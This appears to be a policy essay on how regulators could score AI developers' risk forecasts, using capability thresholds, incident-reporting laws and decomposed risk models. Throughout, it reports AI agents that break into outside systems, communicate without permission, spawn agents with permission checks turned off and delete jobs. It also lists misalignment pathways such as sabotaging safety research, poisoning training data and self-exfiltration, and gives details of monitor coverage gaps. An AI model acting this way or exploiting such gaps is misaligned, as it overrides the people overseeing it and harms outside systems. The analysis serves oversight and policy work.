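OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. Anthropic similarly activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before determining whether the model needed them. In February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, a precaution it had promised for its more capable models, but maintained that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold that would have required a similar analysis.

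These precautions are good for safety but complicate scoring. Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that its next model will have a dangerous ability, and a 30% chance that the model won't have it but tests will be unable to rule it out. If the developer publishes the 10% figure, then declares a crossing as a precaution, and the resolver goes by the declaration, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81. If the developer had required positive proof and declared nothing, the score would have been 0.01.

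Over ten such models, the developer would expect one to be dangerous and would declare four. It would appear to understate the risk by a factor of four, although its forecasts were honest and accurate. A less cautious competitor that declared only proven crossings would look perfectly calibrated. A regulator that scored declarations without adjusting for how cautiously each company makes them would give the better score to the company with the riskier policy.

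The developer could forecast 40% instead, which would be right for a question about declarations. But readers might then think that it saw a 40% chance of a dangerous model. The question has to specify whether the forecast is for a declaration or for a dangerous model.

### Reducing the developer's control

The most obvious remedy is to have an outsider resolve the forecasts. Since August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents from developers and run its own evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise the office on embedded evaluations. Until such arrangements are routine, outsiders' access often depends on the developer. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, but committed a few days later to embedding outside evaluators.

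An outside resolver has no stake in the model's launch, but it can't make a vague threshold precise. As Martino Lena observes, additional experts would still be grading against the companies' own standards. That is why METR could only call a crossing of Anthropic's early-warning threshold "plausible". Instead of answering yes or no, a panel could give a probability that the model had crossed, which would serve as a proxy for the outcome. If the panel gave a probability of 60%, the regulator would score the developer's forecast against 0.6. But a proxy must be right on average, and nobody could easily check whether the panel's probabilities were.

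Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, and require companies to explain their choice at each one. The office could then see which companies are consistent outliers, while leaving the choices to them. For scoring, the explanations would be most useful if companies gave them before the forecast, because a company that has already said how it will count refusals can't easily change its method after seeing the results.

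A question with frozen definitions would go further, fixing the test, the number of attempts, the tools, the treatment of refusals, the cut-off and the last date for testing, as well as the version of the policy. If the developer later changed its policy, the resolver would still apply the old definition until the deadline, and a new question would use the new one. The February rewrite would then not have affected a forecast about entry-level research. The drawback is that everyone may spend a year scoring forecasts against a definition that has turned out to be a poor guide to danger. Somebody must also keep running the old test, which a developer has little reason to do once it has adopted a new one.

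With third-party benchmarks, the developer doesn't control the test or the scoring method, and companies are easier to compare. But an outsider who tests the public version of a model will see its refusals, and only the developer can supply a version without them. A clear result may also be weak evidence about risk, as with o3's early success on the virology test.

The most useful change may be to ask developers for separate forecasts of the test score and of their own declaration that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose a developer gives a 40% chance that a model will score at least 80 on a frozen test this year, and says it would be 90% likely to declare a crossing if that happened and 5% likely if it didn't. Its forecast of a declaration should be 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 5%, or 39%. If a model scores 83 and the developer declares nothing, the first forecast still gets a fair score, and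 the developer has to explain why it did something it had thought only 10% likely.

When judging a developer's catastrophe forecast, the regulator should give much more weight to the developer's record of forecasting test scores than to its record of forecasting its own declarations. A good record on test scores suggests that the developer understands how fast its models are improving. It may forecast declarations well, like release dates, only because it knows its own management.

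## Serious-incident reports as the record of what happened

A forecast about a break-in seems easier to resolve than one about a capability threshold, because a break-in either happens or doesn't. The European Union and California require AI developers to report serious incidents to a public office, and New York will do so from January 2027. A regulator could use these reports to score developers' incident forecasts, if the reports cover the events that were forecast and arrive in time.

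### What developers must report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The duty took effect in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

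The code of practice turns "undue delay" into deadlines, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. In the first report, the developer names the model and gives the dates, the harm, the victims and the chain of events. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. In the code, "resolution" means that the developer has taken corrective measures, not that a forecast has been resolved.

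California's SB 53 covers much less. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or tampering with or theft of them, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
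- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen without deaths, injuries or enormous damage. According to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), California said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its law's threshold. But the break-in seems to fit the European code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI knew of its models' role by 20 July, so a report under the European code would have been due by about 25 July.

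New York's RAISE Act defines incidents in much the same way as California's law (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026).

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
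|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| What to report | Serious cybersecurity breaches, infrastructure disruption, deaths and other serious harm | Deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and some deception by models | Nearly the same as California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's role | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
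| Recipient | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases |
| What the public sees | No incident reports | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 |

### Which reports could resolve a forecast

The AI Office could use the European reports to resolve a yes-or-no question about a named developer. Counting incidents would be harder because the code lets a developer add similar incidents to its report on the first one if they happen within the reporting period. Five break-ins could therefore produce a single report, and the office would have to count the incidents inside each report. Outsiders couldn't check the office's answer because the reports are confidential. Developers need to publish only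 summaries of their safety frameworks and model assessments, and only in some circumstances. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the code for allowing so little public scrutiny.

California's Office of Emergency Services could also resolve questions about a named developer, but the answer would almost always be no. Most of the events the law covers are so severe that forecasts of them are little easier to check than forecasts of a catastrophe.

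The public will get even less information. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and the annual summary will combine incidents without naming companies. Each summary will cover the incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous summary, whenever they happened. If the office reviews an October 2026 incident in February 2027, after publishing its first summary, the incident will appear in the 2028 summary. An outsider could resolve a question about whether the next summary will include any incidents, but not one about OpenAI's incidents in 2026. New York's summaries will have the same limits.

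American federal law places no general duty on companies to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Those disclosures are useful to a resolver because they name the company, but a very large AI developer may not have to disclose a break-in at another company, since it may not matter much to the developer's investors.

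In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while the government verifies what they say. They argue that the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also expect early choices, such as how officials triage that information, to shape California's risk management for years. Triage matters for forecasting too, because it partly determines what counts as an incident. If officials loosen the standard from one year to the next, the count will rise even if nothing else changes.

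### How incidents become a count

The number of incidents in an official record depends on four things:

reported count = true incidents × share detected × share judged reportable × share reported.

Suppose a developer's agents cause 40 incidents in a year. Its monitoring detects 20, its lawyers judge ten of those to be reportable, and it reports all ten. If the developer had forecast ten incidents, it would get an excellent score, even though its agents caused four times as many.

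Now suppose the developer upgrades its monitoring early in the year and detects 90% of the incidents. It finds 36 and reports 18. Under the Poisson model, a forecast with an average of ten gives a 12.5% chance of exactly ten reports but only a 0.7% chance of 18, so the developer's log loss rises from 2.1 to 4.9 nats. A regulator that rejects a forecast of ten when it sees 16 or more reports would conclude that the developer had understated the danger. But the developer's agents caused no more incidents than before, and it's probably safer because it can respond to more of them.

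A developer that had planned the upgrade could have forecast 18 reports and kept its good score. That would show it understood its own monitoring, but the regulator still wouldn't know how many incidents had happened. A developer that files ten reports could have had 40 incidents, or it could have had 12 and detected and reported nearly all of them.

The share of incidents judged reportable depends on the law as well as on the developer. The Hugging Face break-in was not reportable in California but plausibly was in Europe. According to CalMatters (2025), a Stanford University group found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly carried out incident reports. Legal duties should raise the share of reportable incidents that are reported, but the penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York will be able to fine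 one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Two problems that Anthropic found late

Anthropic discovered the four intrusions by Claude models only when it searched old transcripts. In a letter to the company, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) noted that the earliest of the first three had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in, and might not have done the review without that disclosure.

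Casar had also asked how many times in the past year a model that Anthropic used internally had acted outside its authorised container. A resolver would need that number to score forecasts of such incidents, but Casar wrote that Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

Anthropic also discovered late that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on those models. About 50,000 people had access, The Next Web reported, and they exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the filters and the logging, so reviewers had no record of suspicious conversations to examine.

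Anthropic later used a model to search everything people had written on the platforms during that time. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The lapse caused no known harm, so it probably wasn't a serious incident. A resolver might count it as one near miss, or as none if nobody dangerous was using the platforms. Any count of misuse attempts for those eleven months is also in doubt, because Anthropic's usual systems weren't monitoring these conversations.

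Anthropic concluded that the lapse made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. It also now thinks its February risk rating should have been "low" rather than "very low".

### When a question has already resolved "no"

Suppose that in December 2025 Anthropic had given a 20% chance that one of its models would break into an outside system between January and March 2026. A resolver settling the question at the end of June would have answered no, giving a Brier score of 0.04. But the fourth intrusion that Anthropic found had happened in January, so the correct answer was yes and the score should have been 0.64.

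Waiting until the end of the year would have avoided this mistake, but the score would have arrived after Anthropic had replaced some of its models. It's also hard to know how long to wait, because resolvers can measure how long an incident took to find only if somebody has found it, and the incidents that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing from the data.

Late discovery biases scores in favor of low forecasts, because resolvers will rarely record a break-in that never happened but may often miss one that did. If the true chance of a break-in is 30% and only half of break-ins are discovered before the deadline, a developer gets its best expected score by forecasting 15%. The correction for error-prone registers described earlier could remove this bias if the regulator knew that the record missed half of all break-ins. The Brier score for an honest forecast of 30% would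 then rise from 0.49 to 0.89 after a recorded break-in and stay at 0.09 if none was recorded. The two break-ins in Anthropic's case that took longest to emerge are far too few to estimate such a miss rate.

The reporting laws won't solve this problem. Their deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so a report can be on time even if the incident happened months earlier. California and New York let developers amend a report when they learn more, but don't require them to. The European code requires updates while an incident is open, so its reports are more useful for correcting the record.

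### OpenAI's disclosures and public databases

By 16 October, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These disclosures are a better record for a public forecasting contest than an anonymised summary, because they name the developer and describe the events.

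But OpenAI decides which cases to publish and when. It was still adding to the series in October, so a forecasting question about May and June that closed in September could have missed some cases from those months. A long list also doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than a competitor's, since the competitor may have looked less carefully or published less. Openness can also attract attention from the authorities. While OpenAI was disclosing more cases, California's attorney general subpoenaed it for further details about the security of its models, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

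Databases that outsiders run can also depend on what developers disclose, so they may be less neutral than they seem. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a monitor that uses AI to classify events in news articles. It classifies an event as an "incident" if it caused harm and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm. One of the hazards it lists, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, is there because Anthropic published its August risk report. The database would have contained one fewer hazard if Anthropic had kept its concerns to itself, even though its models would have been just as dangerous.

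Other databases have different gaps. The AI Incident Database holds more than 2,000 reports, but it focuses on tangible harms from AI systems already in use, so it would leave out most near misses and many failures that developers catch during testing.

Definitions of an incident also differ. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition, while the OECD's monitor puts potential harms in a separate category. The paper found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and doesn't suggest that its own is ready for practical use. A forecast of the number of incidents could be correct under one definition and far off under another, so a question that relies on a database should name the category and the date on which the resolver will count the entries.

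These databases are best suited to studying visible harm across the whole industry. They are much less useful for comparing developers, because a developer's number of entries depends on how much it discloses and how much journalists cover it.

### Finding the missing incidents

Reading a random sample of transcripts would be a poor way for auditors to estimate how many incidents a developer misses. Anthropic found three intrusions in 141,006 runs. If each had been confined to a single run, an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only a 2% chance of finding any of them. The auditor would have had to read about 58,500 runs for an 80% chance.

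Testing the monitoring directly would be more efficient. An auditor could stage 50 harmless break-ins and count how many the developer noticed. If it noticed 25, its true detection rate would probably be between 36% and 64%. The developer that reported ten incidents judged half of those it detected to be reportable, so it detected 20, and the true total would be between 31 and 56. That range is wide, and it holds only if real break-ins are as easy to notice as staged ones.

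California doesn't yet require developers to accept such audits, although one recent state law creates a voluntary system of approved auditors and another will require AI auditors to register from 2029, as Moses explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The rules could change, since in November the state published recommendations for mandatory independent testing and broader incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

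In August, OpenAI also called for stronger rules, saying that California should require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A common monitoring standard would make developers' incident counts easier to compare, though the proposal might also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

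A developer that improves its monitoring during the year could keep the old system running alongside the new one until the forecast period ends. In the earlier example, the new system would lead to 18 reports, and the developer could show that the old one would have led to only 10. The regulator would score the forecast against 10 and use all 18 to protect the public. Running both systems would take some computing power and staff time, but the developer would no longer lose points for detecting more incidents.

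Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that staff know about and the company doesn't report, but not those that nobody has noticed or whose importance nobody has understood. According to Casar, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw its agents communicating without permission in late May, but the significance never reached the right people. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for California's whistleblower protections, as Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Members of the public can send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the law requires it to review only those from developers.

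Reopening resolved questions when incidents are discovered late would make the record more accurate. But the developer makes most of these discoveries, and it has a reason not to look for them because each one would usually worsen its score. A regulator could publish a provisional score after six months and a final one after two years, and base any penalties on the provisional score. A developer that searched its old transcripts in the second year would then risk only its reputation. It might still delay the search until the provisional score was published, so the regulator would also need to set a minimum standard for monitoring during the first six months.

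Incidents that outsiders find provide a separate check on how many the developer misses. Suppose the developer detects 20 incidents and outsiders find eight, four of which the developer also detected. The developer seems to detect about half of all incidents, which implies a total of about 40. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. With so few incidents, the estimate is rough. An overlap of three would imply a total of about 53, and an overlap of five would imply 32. The method also tends to underestimate the total, because the developer often notices the same incidents that outsiders do.

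A regulator could go further and score developers only on the incidents that outsiders find, so that better internal monitoring would not count against a developer. Merken and Scarcella report that outside researchers have already identified further incidents that allegedly involve agents linked to OpenAI. An outside tip also led Anthropic to discover in April that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models for unauthorised work. But outsiders may need the developer's logs to confirm whose model was responsible, and they are unlikely to notice an agent that attacks only its developer's own network. The number of incidents they find will also rise when more people start looking, as probably happened after the Hugging Face break-in.

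The regulator could therefore ask for two forecasts, one of the incidents the developer will report and one of those outsiders will find first. If a developer expects outsiders to find one incident that it missed and they find six, its monitoring is probably worse than it thought. That would be a good reason to distrust its catastrophe forecast if the forecast assumes staff will notice a dangerous agent in time to stop it.

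## Scoring the parts of a decomposed risk model

A decomposed risk model calculates the probability of a catastrophe from the probabilities of the separate steps that lead to it. For example, to forecast the chance that criminals will use its models to black out an entire country, a developer might make four estimates.

| Step | Developer's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attempts: groups that try to use its models to plan such an attack | 10 a year |
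| AI assistance: share of those groups that get past the models' refusals and the developer's monitoring | 20% |
| Technical success: share of assisted groups that take control of the grid's equipment | 5% |
| Safeguards failing: share of those takeovers that the grid's backup controls don't contain | 2% |

Multiplying them gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.002 blackouts a year, or a yearly chance of about 0.2%.

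Scoring these steps is better than scoring events only loosely related to catastrophe, because a stated formula links each step to the forecast. If 40% of groups turn out to get assistance, the developer has to double its catastrophe forecast to 0.4% or openly change one of its other numbers. If it had instead underestimated how many phishing emails criminals write with its models, nobody could say how much its catastrophe forecast should change.

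### Anthropic's misalignment model

Anthropic's August risk report contains a model of this kind for misalignment. It breaks down the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned models after accounting for the company's defences. The report considers eight pathways to such harm. Models could deliberately do safety research badly, either in general or on selected projects. They could hide weaknesses in code or poison training data to help later misaligned models. They could copy themselves out of the company and operate independently, or keep running inside it without permission. They could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

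Anthropic divides the misalignment behind these pathways into three classes. Known misalignment is a kind that the company has reason to think its models already have. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, so tests should normally reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each class,

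risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated.

The total is the sum of these three risks, the risk from pathways that aren't on the list, and the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment.

Anthropic introduced its risk reports in February, writing that they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the factors in this formula have only verbal ratings, which the table takes from the claims in Anthropic's report.

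| Class of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (one rating for probability and harm together) | | Likely |

Readers can't multiply ratings such as "low" without knowing what probabilities they stand for. Three low factors multiply to one in a thousand if "low" means 10%, but to one in a million if it means 1%. Adding the ratings is difficult too. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment "low", and Mowshowitz points out that the total must be at least "low", because a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. Yet Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" overall.

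The formula also produces an amount of expected harm rather than a probability. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a 0.01% chance of 100 million deaths both come to 10,000 expected deaths. To get a catastrophe forecast, a regulator would need Anthropic to state how much harm counts as a catastrophe and how likely harm on that scale is.

### Which of Anthropic's factors could have answers

The probability of unknown misalignment is the hardest factor to turn into a forecasting question. Under Anthropic's definition, a computation inside the model is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it objectionable, and the computation need not be observable. Someone resolving the question might one day find a misaligned model and answer yes, but could never confidently answer no.

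Known misalignment is easier to score because evaluators can count how often models misbehave. In July the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. According to the outside commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet in ten of those runs, or about 8%. A developer could forecast that percentage for its next model on the same challenge.

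The most promising factor is the fraction of harm left unmitigated. For this factor, Anthropic argues that a model that tried to cause harm would probably try many times, that some attempts would happen where the company monitors activity, that the monitors would flag at least one of them, and that staff would then step in. Several of these steps have measurable rates. The same commentary reports that the monitors cover all of some kinds of agent activity but only 0.2% of others, and that the cyber incidents behind the higher misalignment rating happened where coverage was 0.2%. If an intrusion took 100 separate calls to a model and the monitors sampled each one independently at that rate, the chance of sampling at least one would be 18%.

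A flagged action must also reach a human reviewer. The second stage of Anthropic's monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but according to Mowshowitz, it also discarded most of the real problems in two cases. An outside tester could stage 100 harmless acts of sabotage across the developer's systems, and the developer could forecast how many would reach a reviewer within a week.

Real cases may be harder to resolve than staged ones. An unmonitored Anthropic agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A resolver could say that the monitoring missed the event, but not whether it was misalignment or a mistake.

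### Misuse models built from expert judgement

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has built risk models that combine written scenarios with quantitative estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) applies it to cyberattacks by criminals who use AI.

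The modellers divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They first estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI, based on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They record these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it.

They then ask experts how much AI would change the numbers. The experts see an AI model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and estimate what those scores imply for the steps of an attack. This is a Delphi study, in which experts typically give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The risk model then combines how often attacks start, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do, as SaferAI explains in *Quantitative AI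 risk assessment*. The result is a claim such as "there is a 10% chance that this kind of attack will cause more than $1 billion of damage in a year".

Forecasts of benchmark scores resolve quickly, but scoring a forecast of a model's Cybench result would test only the input to this process. It wouldn't test the experts' judgement about what that result means for a real attack, and the risk estimate depends mostly on that judgement. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI says that relying on two benchmarks is probably the approach's main limitation. Some experts had objected that the benchmark task they saw was barely relevant to the step they had to estimate. SaferAI is adding other evidence, including exercises on simulated networks. These exercises resemble the steps of an attack more closely, so they would be better subjects for scored forecasts.

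For a second model, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed experts about programs that spread from one computer to another by themselves. When the experts assumed that the AI capability in question was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI warns that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

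The worm forecast has a clear deadline, but such attacks are too rare for one year's outcome to show whether the experts were right to triple the forecast. Testing the experts within a few years will require checking their estimates of the individual steps.

### How errors multiply and cancel

If the developer that put the risk of a national blackout at 0.2% was too optimistic by a factor of two at every step, the true figures are 20 attempts, 40%, 10% and 4%. The true risk is then 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.032, or about 3.2% a year. This is sixteen times the forecast, though none of the four errors looks large on its own.

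Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Suppose the model assumes that there are 10 attempts a year and that 20% of groups get assistance, but the true figures are 20 attempts and 10%. Either way, two groups a year get assistance and the total is 0.2%, so a regulator that could somehow check only the total would miss both errors.

The hidden errors would still matter for the developer's decisions. If it considered removing its refusals and monitoring, so that every group got assistance, it would calculate from its own figures that the risk would rise fivefold, to 1%, when it would actually rise tenfold, to 2%. Scoring the steps separately would reveal both errors before the developer relied on them.

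Random errors often cancel. If each of the four true figures is equally likely to be double or half the developer's estimate, there are 16 equally likely combinations. In six, the total is exactly right although every step is wrong. In one, the true risk is 16 times the forecast. The average across all 16 is about 2.4 times the forecast, because doubling a figure adds more than halving it removes. A regulator that knew the steps were this uncertain should therefore treat the 0.2% forecast as about 0.5%, even if it had no reason to think the developer was biased.

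### Which steps resolve within a year

In a chain of unlikely steps, each step happens less often than the one before, so it provides less evidence. In the developer's model, ten groups a year try to get assistance, two get it, and about once every ten years one takes control of grid equipment. The backup controls would therefore face a real test about once a decade and fail about once every 500 years.

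Staged tests can supply some of the missing evidence for the middle steps.

| Step | Real cases to observe | What could resolve it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 a year | A count by a fixed detector, which misses what it can't recognise |
| AI assistance | 10 a year | Hired testers who pose as attackers |
| Technical success | 2 a year | Exercises on a simulated grid |
| Safeguards failing | 1 in 10 years | Drills for separate parts, but not for the whole step |

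If the developer is right that 20% of attempts get assistance, at least 16 of 50 independent staged attempts would get it only about 3% of the time. If the true share is 40%, at least 16 would get it about 90% of the time. Distinguishing the forecast 5% rate of technical success from a 10% rate with similar reliability would take about 200 exercises. Running that many tests is demanding but feasible, whereas waiting for 200 real attacks by assisted groups would take a century.

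The last step can't be tested directly because it depends on how an entire country's grid would behave in an emergency. Engineers can test a backup generator or rehearse a response, but they can't black out a country to see whether the safeguards hold. The harm in Anthropic's formula has the same problem, since nobody can resolve a forecast of how much damage a misaligned model would do after escaping unless one escapes.

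### What the scored steps settle

If scores support the developer's first three estimates, the chance of a blackout is at most about 10% a year, even if the backup controls always fail. That limit is 50 times the developer's forecast.

Scoring the steps separately does more to narrow a dispute. Suppose a critic believes the true figures are 20 attempts, 40%, 10% and 4%, which makes the critic's overall risk estimate sixteen times the developer's. After a year, the evidence supports the developer on attempts and assistance but the critic on technical success. The estimated risk is now 0.4% with the developer's figure for the last step and 0.8% with the critic's. The remaining disagreement is entirely about backup controls, so the two can ask power grid operators, who may know much more about those controls than either of them.

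SaferAI similarly prefers an explicit structure to asking experts for a single overall estimate because the structure makes their disagreements clear. This is useful even for steps that never resolve. With a decomposed model, Blake and Yael, the opponents in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, would have had to divide their very different estimates of catastrophe into parts and say which ones they disagreed about.

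But a developer can also use the structure to hide its optimism. Suppose it privately agrees with the critic that the risk is 3.2% but wants to publish 0.2%. It can report its honest estimates of 20 attempts, 40% and 10%, then put the chance that the safeguards fail at 0.25% instead of 4%, which brings the total to 0.2%. Its excellent scores on the first three steps would then lend credibility to a forecast that is sixteen times too low.

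An outsider examining the model could notice that the developer relies on backup controls to reduce the risk 400-fold. The developer could make this less obvious by splitting the last step into four smaller ones, each with a 22% chance of failure. Their product is still about 0.25%, but no single number looks extreme. A regulator should therefore multiply the probabilities of all the unscored steps and ask the developer to justify the result.

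### When steps share a cause

Multiplying steps gives the right answer only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's factoring an "accounting identity", meaning it is true by definition, and doubts that anyone could measure the factors. The danger is that people estimate the factors separately and forget the conditions.

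Several parts of Anthropic's risk model share a possible cause of failure. The report's first claim is that the company's AI models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around its oversight without being noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the report's other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose the claim has a 90% chance of being true. Suppose also that, if it is true, severe misalignment has a 1% chance of existing unnoticed and 5% of the resulting harm would go unmitigated, and that these figures rise to 20% and 80% if it is false.

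Averaged over the two cases, the chance of misalignment is 2.9% and the unmitigated share is 12.5%, which gives a product of about 0.36%. The correct calculation multiplies the two factors within each case before averaging, which gives 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 16%, or about 1.6%. Treating the factors as independent understates the risk by a factor of 4.5, even though both averages are right.

Mowshowitz's objection to the sixth claim is also about dependence. Anthropic thinks it is somewhat likely to mitigate the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He replies that if such misalignment exists, the company has already failed to notice it, and so is unlikely to have mitigated it. The relevant estimate is how well the defences would work if the tests had already missed the problem.

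Step scores can also miss dependence between steps. In the blackout example, suppose half the groups are skilled. Of the skilled groups, 36% would get assistance and 10% could take control of the grid. Of the unskilled groups, 4% would get assistance and none could take control. The averages match the developer's forecasts of 20% and 5%, and separate tests on typical attackers would confirm both. But 90% of the groups that get assistance are skilled, so 9% of assisted groups would succeed rather than 5%. Testers could detect this by running the steps in sequence, so that only teams that got past the model's refusals went on to attack the simulated grid.

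### Pathways that nobody listed

A developer can estimate every step correctly and still miss the most likely route to catastrophe. If it lists eight pathways with a 0.02% chance each, its forecast is about 0.16%. An omitted pathway with a 0.5% chance would make the true total about four times as high, without changing the score of any listed step. SaferAI acknowledges in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that it can't model every attack, so it models representative scenarios.

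Anthropic's seventh claim is that its threat modelling is sufficient. Mowshowitz disputes this because the company wrote its own list of eight dangers and then explained how it had dealt with each one. Success against dangers it had prepared for doesn't show how it would cope with one it hadn't listed. He also thinks the list concentrates on deliberate harm, whereas most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in happened while agents were pursuing other goals.

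Offensive hacking is not one of the dangers that the August report rates, yet Anthropic gave recent hacking incidents as its reason for raising the misalignment rating. It was sensible to respond to that evidence, but because the formula didn't include it, the company couldn't use the formula to calculate how much to raise the rating.

A regulator could partly test whether a developer's list of risk pathways is complete by asking the developer to forecast what share of next year's serious incidents will fit one of them. An outside panel would judge whether a much worse version of each incident would fit. None of Anthropic's eight pathways obviously covers the four intrusions by Claude models, since the pathways that concern outside organisations are about AI developers and governments. If a developer had given each incident a 90% chance of fitting, and the incidents were independent, the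 chance of all four not fitting would have been 1 in 10,000. But they weren't independent, because Anthropic traced all four to tests from the same evaluation partner. Counted as one event, they had a 10% chance of not fitting, so they should have reduced confidence in the list without discrediting it.

### Naming the resolvable steps in advance

If developers chose which steps to score after seeing the results, they would choose the ones they had got right. To prevent this, a regulator could require each developer to publish the structure of its model before the forecast period. The developer would list the steps that will resolve and state when each will resolve, by what rule, and who will decide. It would also give a probability for every step, including those that nobody can score.

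Developers might still offer only the easiest steps for scoring, so the regulator could select some itself, favoring those that reduce the forecast most. In the blackout example, it would learn more by testing the 5% rate of technical success than by testing a step the developer had put at 90%, because raising 90% to 100% would barely change the total. For steps that can't resolve, an outside panel could publish its own estimates next to the developer's. Readers could then compare the catastrophe forecasts produced by the two sets of estimates, with the scored steps the same in both.

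Someone with inside access would have to resolve many of these steps. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR has started to receive access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Such a team could check how much activity the monitors cover and run the staged sabotage tests. It might still disagree with the company about less clear-cut steps, as METR did about the early-warning threshold for automated research. The rule for each step should therefore specify whose decision counts.

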